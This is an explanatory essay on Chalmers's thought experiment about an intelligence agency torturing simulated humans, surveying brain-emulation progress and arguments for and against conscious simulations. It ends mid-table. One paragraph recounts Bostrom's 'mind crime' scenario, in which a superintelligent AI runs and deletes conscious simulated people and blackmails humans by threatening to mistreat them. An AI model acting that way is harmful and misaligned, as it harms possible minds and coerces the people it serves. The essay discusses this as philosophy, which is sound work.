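# Is it wrong to torture simulated humans? The intelligence agency case and the question of consciousness

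## What is the simulated torture case?

The simulated torture case is a thought experiment in ethics and the philosophy of mind about what people are morally permitted to do to beings that exist only inside a computer. It comes from chapter 18 of David Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022), a book that uses virtual worlds to think about old philosophical problems.

Chalmers describes the case briefly on page 339. An intelligence agency wants to learn how human beings react to torture, so it creates simulated humans with fully functioning simulated brains and tortures them inside the simulation. Chalmers asks whether this would be acceptable or horrific. He says a natural reaction is that the torture "would be morally horrific" if the victims are conscious and suffer, but "would perhaps be morally acceptable" if they are unconscious and do not suffer.

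He builds up to the intelligence agency case with milder examples. Cosmologists already simulate galaxies and stars without needing permission from an ethics board, and simulating the evolution of plants would hardly be different. Ethical problems arise when the simulated being has a mind, and the torture chamber is his extreme example.

The word "perhaps" appears in only one of the two verdicts, and Chalmers has good reason to put it there. Suffering would be enough by itself to condemn the agency. The absence of suffering removes one objection and leaves room for others, for instance that people who spend their days torturing lifelike humans may grow cruel. There is also a gap between the verdicts. A sim could be conscious and yet feel no distress at all, and neither sentence covers it. (Chalmers takes up creatures of this sort a few pages later, under the name of philosophical Vulcans.)

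A sim is a simulated human whose brain, body and surroundings all run on a computer. When a sim eats breakfast, the toast and the kitchen are computation too. A creature is conscious if it has experiences, such as tasting coffee, so that there is something it is like to be that creature. Suffering is experience that feels bad to the one who has it, such as agony, terror or despair. A creature is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, as a dog can when it enjoys its dinner or dreads the vet. Sentience is narrower than consciousness, because a mind might see colours and follow arguments without ever feeling pleased or hurt. In ordinary English, "sentience" means roughly the same thing as consciousness, as Chalmers notes, but Peter Singer, the philosopher whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) inspired the modern animal-rights movement, uses it only for the capacity to suffer or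 to enjoy, which is the more useful sense for a case about torture.

A being has moral status if people must take its welfare into account for its own sake. Wanton cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog, while smashing a rock may wrong the rock's owner but is not bad for the rock.

### Games, headsets and daydreams

Violence against a video-game character differs from the agency's torture of simulated humans, even though both take place in virtual worlds. Chalmers's *Précis of Reality+* defines a virtual world as an interactive, computer-generated environment, and reserves "virtual reality" for environments that are also immersive, as with a headset. A desktop game and the agency's torture chamber both meet the first definition. But the game character is only a moving shape, some recorded screams and a set of rules for when to play them. No part of the program functions as a brain, so the character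 cannot be wronged. One can still worry about what such games do to the people who play them, and the same worry would apply to the agency's interrogators.

A living person who enters a virtual world through a headset still has an ordinary brain, so if another user torments her there, her distress is real. People can disagree about how serious a virtual assault is compared with a physical one. The agency case raises a more basic doubt about whether the simulated victim feels anything.

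Imagining torture comes closer to what the agency does. A novelist writing an interrogation scene, or an interrogator rehearsing one in his head, also predicts how a person would react, and nobody suffers except perhaps the person imagining it. But the novelist relies on general knowledge of people, while the agency recreates a person's brain in simulation and lets it react.

### The argument in steps

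Written out as an argument, the horrified reaction looks like this:

1. The simulated brain is conscious.
2. The sim suffers when the agency tortures it.
3. Suffering of that kind counts morally, even though the sufferer runs on a computer.
4. Nothing the agency stands to gain outweighs it.

It follows that the agency acts wrongly. The numbering is not Chalmers's, and he leaves step 4 unspoken.

Each step can be disputed. Someone who thinks that simulating a brain no more produces experience than simulating a storm produces rain will reject step 1, and therefore step 2, since suffering is a kind of experience. Someone else might accept that the sim is conscious but doubt that it suffers, perhaps because the program leaves out whatever makes pain hurt. A critic of step 3 accepts that the sim is in agony but discounts its agony because it is only a sim. A person who accepts steps 1 to 3 may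 still think the torture is justified if what the interrogators learn would save many lives.

Chalmers accepts step 1. In an earlier chapter of *Reality+*, he argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original. He finds it somewhat implausible that ordinary humans matter more than sims merely because they live in the top-level universe, or that brief simulations count for less because they end sooner. He thinks that if our world were a simulation, its makers would not be entitled to kill five of us to save one of their own, and that humans are under the same constraint toward conscious people in the simulations they create.

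He is much less explicit about what the agency might gain. The pages just before the case discuss whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save several others, so his readers have just been thinking about the conflict between good results and forbidden acts. Yet he gives the verdict "horrific" without saying what the agency wants the information for. A reader who shares the verdict may be assuming that no purpose could justify the torture, or may not have thought of one.

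### Lem's toy kingdom and Bostrom's mind crime

Stanisław Lem wrote about simulated victims before Chalmers did. In his story "The Seventh Sally" (1965), the robot inventor Trurl meets a deposed tyrant stranded on an asteroid, who begs for his throne back. Trurl refuses, but builds him a miniature kingdom with tiny people to oppress and goes home pleased with himself. His friend Klapaucius is appalled. Trurl protests that the little subjects are only a model and that their cries are an arrangement of electrons. Klapaucius replies that you could describe any sufferer that way, and that nobody can physically produce their suffering as proof. When the two return to put things right, they find that the subjects have already overthrown their king.

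That quarrel covers nearly the whole dispute over steps 1 and 2. Step 4 hardly arises, since the tyrant wants only the pleasure of ruling.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a motive much closer to the agency's. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he used the term "mind crime" for wrongs that a very capable AI might do to minds inside its own computations. To understand human psychology, such an AI might run simulated people detailed enough to be conscious, put them through all kinds of situations, and delete them once it had learned what it wanted. It might also blackmail people outside the simulation by threatening to mistreat conscious sims. In the agency case the motive is still to gather information, but humans are in charge. Blame is easier to assign there because the staff intend the torture, whereas in Bostrom's version the victims can be a by-product of prediction.

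### How a brain emulation would be made

Chalmers's phrase "fully functioning simulated brains" narrows the case more than it may seem to. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulations from emulations, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of physical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary, which may imitate the writer very well but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

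Philosophers tend to use "simulation" for both. But the distinction matters to the agency, because if it only wanted matching outputs, it could try to predict reactions from old interrogation records without simulating a brain. The agency Chalmers describes has chosen something much closer to emulation, and step 1 is persuasive mostly because of that choice.

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its causal workings. Work on one would begin while the animal is alive. Researchers record its neurons with electrodes, or with fluorescent molecules that brighten when a cell is active, and they stimulate chosen cells to see which others respond. After the animal dies, they fix its brain chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image every section with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from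 one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons touch each other and at how many points.

A connectome computes nothing until someone adds rules. In the fruit-fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. In its basic form the rule is

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I$$

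where *V* is the neuron's voltage, *I* is the input it receives, and *τ* fixes how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value. When *V* crosses a threshold the neuron fires, sends a signal onwards and resets. The strength of that signal depends on the number of synapses (points of contact) between the two cells, multiplied by a single constant for the entire brain, with a sign that says whether the sender excites or inhibits. Running the model means letting a computer update all the neurons again and again in small steps of time. To get behaviour out of it, programmers connect it to a simulated body, which supplies sensations and turns the brain's output into movement.

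Very little of this comes from measurement. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the map in the fly model supplies only the layout and the number of contacts. Another model predicted which chemical each synapse releases. Thresholds and time constants are the same for all neurons because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

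### Worm, fly, mouse and human in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain, in large part because of its size. The table's neuron counts and mapped shares come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and its costs come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a three-page summary of the same project.

| | Neurons | Share of brain mapped at the level of synapses | Estimated cost of an emulation project |
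|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | all | $10 million or more |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | all | low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% | $1 billion or more |
| Human | about 86 billion | 0.00007% | $10 billion or more |

The human figure is best read as a minimum. In the same summary, the budget for a human connectome alone is $100 billion, or a little over a dollar per neuron, and the trend line doesn't reach a dollar per neuron until around 2030. The price was about $16,000 per neuron in 1986.

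Estimates for the mouse show how quickly such numbers can change. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now gives about five years and $100 million. The savings would come from a polymer that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, protein barcodes that give each neuron its own colour, and software that does most of the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the barcoding as unproven at scale, so the lower price is still a projection.

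Even a worm has proved hard to simulate. Researchers have had a map of its neural connections since 1986, and the open project OpenWorm has been building a full model since 2011, yet the best recent models reproduce little beyond simple movement. An essay in The Transmitter (2026), a neuroscience news site, attributes this to the recordings, which are too small to support a neuron-by-neuron model of the worm's behaviour and came from different worms.

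The boldest claims have been about the fruit fly. Shiu's model covers more than 127,000 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that it got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and it includes almost none of the slower chemical signalling that adjusts activity in a living brain. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly". According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had connected Shiu's published work to a virtual body but had not released the part that connected them. The French site Phonandroid, in *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), reported doubts from neuroscientists in Montréal and at Harvard, who found too little in the company's blog post to support the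 claim. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, cited 91% behavioural accuracy, the same number as in the tests of Shiu's model, which had no body. He also said that his team believes the simulated fly is conscious in a limited way.

A better map came out in September. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Hobbyists soon had versions of it playing video games, and a Reddit user worried that they were torturing a virtual fly, a very small version of the agency case. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. That is good evidence against calling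 the flies "uploaded", but it leaves open whether a model that did run the full loop would feel anything. The same question would arise even for a very good emulation.

Scientists have mapped and modelled only parts of the mouse brain. They have mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and modelled a column of it with some 230,000 neurons. Nobody can record the whole brain at single-cell resolution, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes that can pick out single cells reach only a millimetre or so below the surface. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years is hard to reconcile with these limits.

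The closest thing to a human brain model ran at Fudan University in China. The team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Asimov Press calls even this effort "basic". The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. After they tuned the model to brain scans of volunteers, it could predict moderately well how people would rate pictures for emotion. The model reproduces some human reactions but not any real person's wiring, so it is a simulation by the definitions above.

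The real map of human wiring covers only about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when the map was first released. Imaging an entire human brain within a decade would take some 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. Emulating a human brain would therefore require working out what neurons do from their shape, wiring and chemistry, a problem that is unsolved even for small animals.

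In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* reported scientists' estimates that emulating a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish was three to eight years away, and emulating a human a few decades away. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a different approach, a five-year plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists have yet to collect. It notes open questions about whether the plan is feasible or would be very useful. A model trained this way could become very good at predicting a brain's activity without copying anyone's wiring. That would make it a better simulation, but still not the kind of brain that Chalmers's agency has on its computers.

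## Would a fully functioning simulated brain be conscious?

Suppose the agency solves every engineering problem and ends up with a working emulation of a human brain. Chalmers thinks the emulation would be conscious, and his main reason is a thought experiment that he published long before *Reality+*. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defended a principle of "organizational invariance": if two systems have the same fine-grained functional organization, they have the same experiences, whatever materials they consist of. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the way pain hurts.)

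Functional organization has a precise meaning here. Divide a system into parts, list the states each part can be in, and write down how each part's next state depends on the present states of all the parts and on whatever comes in from outside:

$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t), \ldots, s_n(t), x(t)\big)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>(t)* is the state of part *i* at time *t*, *x(t)* is the input, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the rule for that part. Similar rules determine the outputs. A computer has the same organization as a brain if one can match its physical parts to the brain's parts so that matched parts follow corresponding rules. The parts must also be in matching states at time *t*, because a sleeping twin may have your wiring without your experiences. Chalmers wants the parts to be small enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and he thinks single neurons are probably small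 enough.

The principle belongs to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and what its parts do. Chalmers, though, offers it as a law of nature rather than a truth of logic. He accepts that we can coherently imagine a philosophical zombie, a being with human organisation and behaviour but no experience, but denies that one could exist in the actual world.

### One neuron at a time

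In one thought experiment, a woman at a basketball game sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd roar and has a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a silicon chip. Sensors on the chip detect the electrical and chemical signals from neighbouring cells, and the chip computes how the neuron would have responded and sends out the same signals. The rest of her brain receives what it would have received from the neuron, so her behaviour stays the same.

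Then the surgeons replace a neighboring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, so the sensors between them are unnecessary. The surgeons continue until they have replaced every neuron with a chip. If the glia, the brain's supporting cells, turn out to matter, the surgeons replace those too. Chalmers calls the final system Robot, and it still cheers at the game and complains of a headache.

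If Robot has no experience at all, as a critic says, then the woman's experience must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

If her consciousness disappeared all at once, then replacing a single neuron ended everything she saw, heard and felt. Surgeons could turn her whole experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. They could narrow the change down to a few molecules inside the cell. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, because any point at which the change happened would be arbitrary, and he knows of no other fundamental law of nature with such a jump in it.

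If experience disappeared gradually, someone halfway along would have experience that had faded but not gone. Chalmers calls him Joe. Joe sees murky pink where the uniforms are bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels a very mild twinge instead of a headache. But his brain has the same organization as the original, so he raves about the colours and complains about the noise. If the agency tortured him, he would beg for mercy and believe he was in agony while feeling something like a pinprick. Joe is rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks we have good reason to believe that conscious beings are not like that, and concludes that experience would not fade at all, so Robot is as conscious as the woman was.

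People sometimes badly misjudge their own experience. Some blind patients, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their behaviour and their ability to tell things apart fade too.

This argument shows at most that Robot feels something, which is not enough for a case about torture, since a sim might in principle scream while feeling pleasantly warm. Chalmers has another argument, meant to show that Robot's experiences are the same as the woman's. Suppose that Robot sees blue where the woman sees red. Then somewhere in the series there must be two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Suppose we build the chip circuit that makes the difference, install it in the first brain as a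 backup, and add a switch. When someone flips the switch, the apple on the desk looks blue to the subject instead of red, and flipping it back makes the apple look red again. The colours "dance" before the subject's eyes, but because the brain's organization never changes, the subject never notices. Chalmers finds this even less credible than Joe's condition. The molecules in everyone's brain change constantly, and if such changes could alter experience without anyone noticing, the colours we see might be switching now.

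In 1995, David Chalmers considered the dancing qualia argument stronger than the fading qualia argument. He has since reversed that ranking, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025).

To get from these arguments to the agency's sims, one has to accept four claims:

1. Chips could take over from neurons without changing the brain's functional organization.
2. Replacing one neuron could not make all experience vanish.
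3. A rational and attentive person cannot be wrong about nearly all of their own experience.
4. A program on a general-purpose computer can have the same organization as a brain made of chips.

A critic has to deny at least one of them, and each has its deniers.

### Could Joe be wrong about everything he feels?

John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough to have a mind, described the replacement differently. As the chips go in, your conscious experience shrinks, and you know it. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see, you want to shout that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice calmly report a red object. In this version, you are not mistaken about your experience, but you can no longer control what you say.

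Chalmers answers that nothing physical in the brain corresponds to this horror. The surviving neurons do exactly what they would have done without the operation, and before the operation that activity amounted to thoughts about basketball. The chips are assumed not to think. The answer works well against anyone who believes that thoughts depend on what brains do, as Searle did.

Ned Block, a philosopher who has criticised functionalism since the 1970s, has a better objection. He argues that the thought experiment begs the question, as Anil Seth reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). If consciousness depends on the material, then experience does change as the chips go in, but the person need not notice, because a change in experience is not always experienced as a change. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers'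 Dancing Qualia Argument*, find the same confusion in the case of the switch. Block also disputes the claim that Joe functions properly, because Joe's introspection goes wrong every time, which looks like a malfunction. Chalmers says Joe functions as well as the original person because the two have the same organization, but part of his disagreement with Block is whether the same organization guarantees proper functioning.

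Chalmers imagines testing this by having the switch installed in his own head, and says he would report that his experience stayed the same throughout. He grants that this would not be proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. It would be weaker than he suggests, because a person whose experience had changed would give the same report. The organization that produces reports is the same in both cases, so the report cannot favour one hypothesis over the other. His argument depends instead on the general principle that rational people know roughly what they are feeling, and everyone who has ever confirmed that principle had a brain made of neurons.

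Mogensen calls the fading argument perhaps the strongest for his opponents' view, and resists it without accepting either fading or sudden disappearance. Suppose that the vivid experience of the game is a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, in the way that water is liquid H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because nobody can say exactly how much of a brain must consist of cells. Joe definitely has the vivid experience early in the series and definitely lacks it late in the series. In between, there is no fact of the matter about whether he has it, and at no stage does he have a dim version of it. So Joe never misdescribes a faint experience, and one cannot truly say of any particular neuron that consciousness ended there.

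A drawback of Mogensen's proposal is that it can be indeterminate whether anyone is there to have an experience. Many people find this hard to accept because it is hard to imagine a borderline case of feeling something. The proposal also requires conscious activity to be a pattern across the whole brain, which is a respectable but disputed view in neuroscience. Mogensen takes this idea from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain architecture would fail to be conscious. Still, the proposal is coherent, which is enough to show that a critic need not believe in Joe.

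### Nations, rainstorms and software

A brain made of chips still differs from a sim, because each chip is a physical object in the place of a neuron, while a sim's neurons are entries in a computer's memory that processors update in turn.

Chalmers crosses this gap with the help of an old objection. Block had pointed out that a whole nation could organise itself like a brain. He suggested China, with each citizen following a neuron's rules and passing signals to the others, and the whole crowd controlling an artificial body. Surely, he thought, this would not create an extra mind that feels pain when someone pinches the body. (At the level of neurons the numbers fall short. Each of China's 1.4 billion people would have to play about sixty.)

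Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion brain cells should produce a mind, "and yet it happens". He then applies his own argument to the nation. If tiny people who follow the neurons' rules replace the neurons one at a time, the same dilemma about fading returns. Each tiny person could then take over more neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. If the marks on paper still affect one another in the right pattern, Chalmers thinks the system as a whole has experiences. The person doesn't feel them and only helps the marks affect one another, much as a processor does when it updates a simulated neuron.

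Disbelief that a stack of paper could be in agony is weak evidence against the premises, since nobody would have predicted consciousness from looking at neurons either. Many readers will still take it as a reason to reject them.

A more precise worry is about what counts as a part. If an object can be divided into parts in any way at all, a bucket of water may briefly have the organization of a brain, because some grouping of its molecules will happen to go through the right states. Seth cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who would rule out such groupings by requiring parts to play their roles through their own causal powers. Shiller doubts that current neural networks meet that condition. It is unclear whether a simulated neuron could. Its memory entries influence later entries, but only because a processor reads them and writes the new ones.

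Searle's best-known remark about simulation is that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so we have no reason to expect a simulation of a brain to produce a mind. The usual answer is that simulating some things does reproduce them. A commenter in the online discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really does add and multiply. Searle's comparison supports his conclusion only if consciousness is more like wetness than like addition, which people disagree about.

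Chalmers, like Douglas Hofstadter before him, adds that a simulated storm could feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth correctly objects that this assumes the simulated person can feel anything. But the storm comparison alone proves no more than the calculator does. It shows that a simulation need not have the properties of what it simulates, so a defender of conscious sims has to give a reason why consciousness carries over, and Chalmers offers the replacement argument.

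### Integrated information

According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, the agency could simulate a brain perfectly and produce almost no consciousness, because consciousness depends on the machine's physical causal structure, not on the program it runs.

The theory measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. For example, if two switches each copy the other's last position, anyone who knows where both stand now can work out where both will stand next, which is two bits of information. With the wires between them cut, neither switch's position helps predict its own next position, so the separate parts give zero bits. The difference, two bits, is the integrated information. If each switch instead keeps its own position, the pair still gives two bits, but cutting them apart loses nothing, so their integrated information is zero.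 Early versions of the theory worked roughly like this. Later versions are far more complicated but still compare the whole with its parts.

A living brain should score high because its neurons are physical things with dense loops of connections. The physical parts of an ordinary computer are transistors, each of which affects only a few others, and their wiring is much the same whether the machine is simulating a brain or a galaxy. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), an interview about the book, Chalmers says that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch base their verdict on the serial core through which conventional computers run everything. He is "very dubious", since billions of simulated neurons still interact and he sees no reason why a common processor mediating between them should matter. If Tononi and Koch are right, he adds, they have only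 discovered that consciousness requires parallel organization, and one could run the simulation on a parallel machine.

Existing parallel computers would not satisfy the theory, because it requires hardware whose physical parts affect one another as neurons do. In the human-scale model at Fudan University, each processor handled some six million neurons one after another. Building hardware that meets the requirement would be close to building an electronic brain.

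Defenders of the theory can accept the neuron-by-neuron part of Chalmers's story, provided the chips are wired like the cells they replace. They disagree with him once software replaces the chips, because from then on a machine can claim to be conscious when it is not. They can also accept abrupt changes in consciousness. According to the theory, only the grouping of parts with the highest score is conscious, and a small change in wiring can alter which grouping that is. Chalmers's objection that any breaking point would be arbitrary is weaker when a formula determines that point. But in 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that under the same formula, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would score higher than a human brain, and Tononi accepted the conclusion. Anyone who finds a conscious grid absurd has a reason to distrust what the theory implies about sims.

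### Does consciousness require a living brain?

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties that a computer simulation lacks. In Seth's formulation, only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His article is probably the fullest recent defence, and he says *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has published it with 50 commentaries. *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (Chirimuuta, 2026) summarises Block's framing of the dispute as whether consciousness depends on the role a computation plays or on the material that carries it out.

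Seth's case is largely that what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons by drifting through cell membranes, so a replacement chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties their signals to a metabolism that a chip doesn't have. Engineers deliberately keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that the same program gives the same result on any machine, but there was no evolutionary pressure for a similar separation in brains.

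These facts count against the surgeons' chips more than against the agency's sims. Everything in a sim is software, including the nitric oxide, so adding more chemistry just takes more computation. Seth accepts that computers can simulate any mechanism at least approximately. He needs his positive argument to show that an accurate simulation would lack experience.

Seth's argument starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Our experience is the brain's best guess about what causes those signals. Some of these guesses concern the inside of the body, such as heartbeat and blood chemistry, and mainly serve to keep the body alive. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are experiences of this kind, which would explain why they feel good or bad. Even single cells work to stay alive, by continually rebuilding the material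 they are made of. A computer doesn't do this. So if experience grows out of this self-maintenance, a simulated brain has no experience, just as a simulated stomach digests no food.

The last inference is the weak point. Even if emotions evolved to regulate a living body, it doesn't follow that a system has to be alive to have them, any more than the evolution of wings shows that only living things can fly. In one of the commentaries, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness* (2026) complains more generally that biological naturalists do not always make clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. Seth claims only that his arguments make functionalism less plausible, and that its defenders should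 stop treating it as the default.

If Seth is right, the agency could still get what it wants. He thinks intelligence is mostly about doing things, so an accurate enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may be real intelligence. The sims would react to the interrogators much as people do, but would feel nothing.

### Is a perfect simulation available?

Chalmers's argument in *Reality+* starts by supposing that a computer perfectly simulates every neuron, every glial cell and all the electrochemical activity in a brain. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) replies in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* that "perfect" has no clear meaning here. A simulation can only be more or less similar to a brain, since a signal might arrive a millisecond late or two processes might be slightly less in step. Replacing neurons with chips will change many such details, and the changes will show up in behaviour,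 at first by a millisecond here and a millimetre there. The argument therefore can't assume that behaviour stays exactly the same, and without that premise nothing rules out that experience changes too, "first a little, then a lot".

Besides the sharp spikes that neurons send to one another, brains show slow electrical rhythms that spread over large regions as ions move back and forth across cell membranes. Drawing on Bruno van Swinderen's research on flies, Godfrey-Smith suggests that the rhythms influence which neurons fire and when, that the spikes in turn influence the rhythms, and that experience depends on both together. He calls this "the bet I would make". A computer can calculate the numbers that describe such a rhythm, but he thinks a mind would need an actual rhythm, with parts that really influence one another in the right way. *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is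 not computation*, a more recent essay by Godfrey-Smith, extends the case with research on animals from bees to jellyfish.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that a simulation only needs to be as precise as the brain's own noise allows. A sim only has to be humanlike, and human brains are noisy. Any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later than it did, and the person would still have behaved sensibly. He also denies that a computer merely describes the brain's rhythms, because parts of the machine really affect other parts in an oscillating pattern that is, at some level of abstraction, the same as the brain's. He thinks the real disagreement is about which level matters for consciousness. He expects that neuron replacement may become possible in the coming decades, which would provide evidence about whether patients report anything strange.

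In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) pointed out in reply that he had never said sims must be perfect copies. He was objecting to Chalmers's use of perfect copies as a premise in arguing that sims can be conscious.

Godfrey-Smith is right about what Chalmers wrote, but the argument survives in a weaker form. Joe's case was absurd because he called a faint pink a brilliant red, and timing differences of a few milliseconds don't make that less absurd. If the replacements cause only changes as small as those noise causes anyway, then either experience stays roughly as it was or people become badly wrong about it. If they cause much larger changes, the result is not a fully functioning brain, and the agency has failed to build what it wanted. Godfrey-Smith can still say that reports are a crude measure of experience, and that a good deal of experience might change before anyone's reports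 did.

Eric Mandelbaum is also sceptical about emulation in *Everything and More* (2022). He grants that computational theories of mind make it look possible in principle, and that the mapping of neural connections makes it look possible in practice. But he thinks optimism about it as a route to immortality or to machines cleverer than humans is misplaced. He ends by arguing for a biological theory of consciousness and drawing lessons about the limits of computational theories. If consciousness is biological, the agency could build a sim with a fully functioning simulated brain and it might still feel nothing.

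### Panpsychism and digital brains

Panpsychists hold that consciousness, or something from which it is made, is a basic feature of matter, like mass and charge. In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) argue that this view gives us reason to doubt that a computer would be conscious, even though computers are made of matter.

Their reasoning depends on the difference between analogue and digital machines. In an old thermometer, the mercury expands as the temperature rises. A digital thermometer can represent that expansion in ones and zeros, but nothing inside it expands. Recent findings suggest that brains are at least partly analogue. The size of a neuron's spike can matter, not just whether it occurs, and neurons also influence one another through continuously varying electric fields. Experience seems analogue too, since orange can shade into red by degrees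 too fine to count. If brains produce rich experience by working directly on the basic qualities of matter, a digital model may represent the process without arranging those qualities. The sims would then have no experience, or a jumble of experience unrelated to how they behave.

Summers and Arvan do not claim that panpsychism is true or that anyone can say how likely their picture is. Panpsychists don't have to accept it either. A digital computer is also a physical object with continuously varying voltages, so on the panpsychist view it has the raw material for consciousness, and the difficulty is explaining how small bits of experience combine into one mind. If they combine according to functional organization, a sim's would combine too. Chalmers has taken panpsychism seriously for decades while defending organizational invariance. Still, the possibility of jumbled experience is awkward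 for the agency case, because a sim in that condition would be conscious but its screams would be no guide to what it felt.

### What philosophers believe

Chalmers helps run the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he says that the 2020 edition put 100 questions to about 2,000 of them. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while roughly 3% took that view of the systems of the time. About a third of respondents favoured functionalism, the most popular theory of consciousness. When asked about uploading, which replaces a person's brain with a digital emulation, just over a quarter said the person would survive and a little over half said the person would die.

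A philosopher who answers "death" to the uploading question may think that the emulation would feel nothing, or that it would be a conscious copy and therefore a different person. The survey doesn't separate these views, although the agency's victims could suffer on the second and not on the first. The question about AI is also an imperfect guide, because an AI system need not resemble a brain. Someone could doubt that a clever program would ever be conscious and still think that an accurate emulation would be.

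Experts on AI seem more confident about AI consciousness than philosophers are. A 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), found a median estimate of a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. These are opinions about dates as well as consciousness, from people trained mostly in engineering. Schwitzgebel also lists prominent doubters, including Seth, Godfrey-Smith, Block, Searle, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

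Chalmers favours functionalism but calls biological views "serious possibilities". In the interview he says he believes simulations can be conscious but could be wrong "because nobody understands consciousness". He would want some people to stay biological while others upload, in case the uploads turn out to be zombies. In *Reality+* he puts the chance that we live in a simulation at at least 25% or so. Most of that presumably comes from scenarios in which our brains are part of the simulation, since he thinks these would be easier to create in large numbers. We know that we are conscious, so those scenarios require conscious sims to be possible. His confidence that they are possible should therefore be well above the chance that somebody has built us. Godfrey-Smith gives 10% to the possibility of conscious humanlike sims in a broad sense. That is low, but he is one of the best-informed sceptics,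 and few people would torture someone if there were a 10% chance that the victim could feel it.

### Ordinary chips and brainlike hardware

The agency could run its sims on the processors that data centres use now, or on neuromorphic hardware, which is designed to resemble a nervous system. Some neuromorphic chips pass spikes between artificial neurons, while others use analogue circuits in which a voltage rises and falls as a neuron's does. Nobody has built neuromorphic hardware on the scale of a human brain, but theories of consciousness disagree about whether the choice of hardware would matter.

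| View | Sim on ordinary chips | Sim on brainlike hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's functionalism | Conscious, if the organization is fine-grained enough | Conscious, for the same reason |
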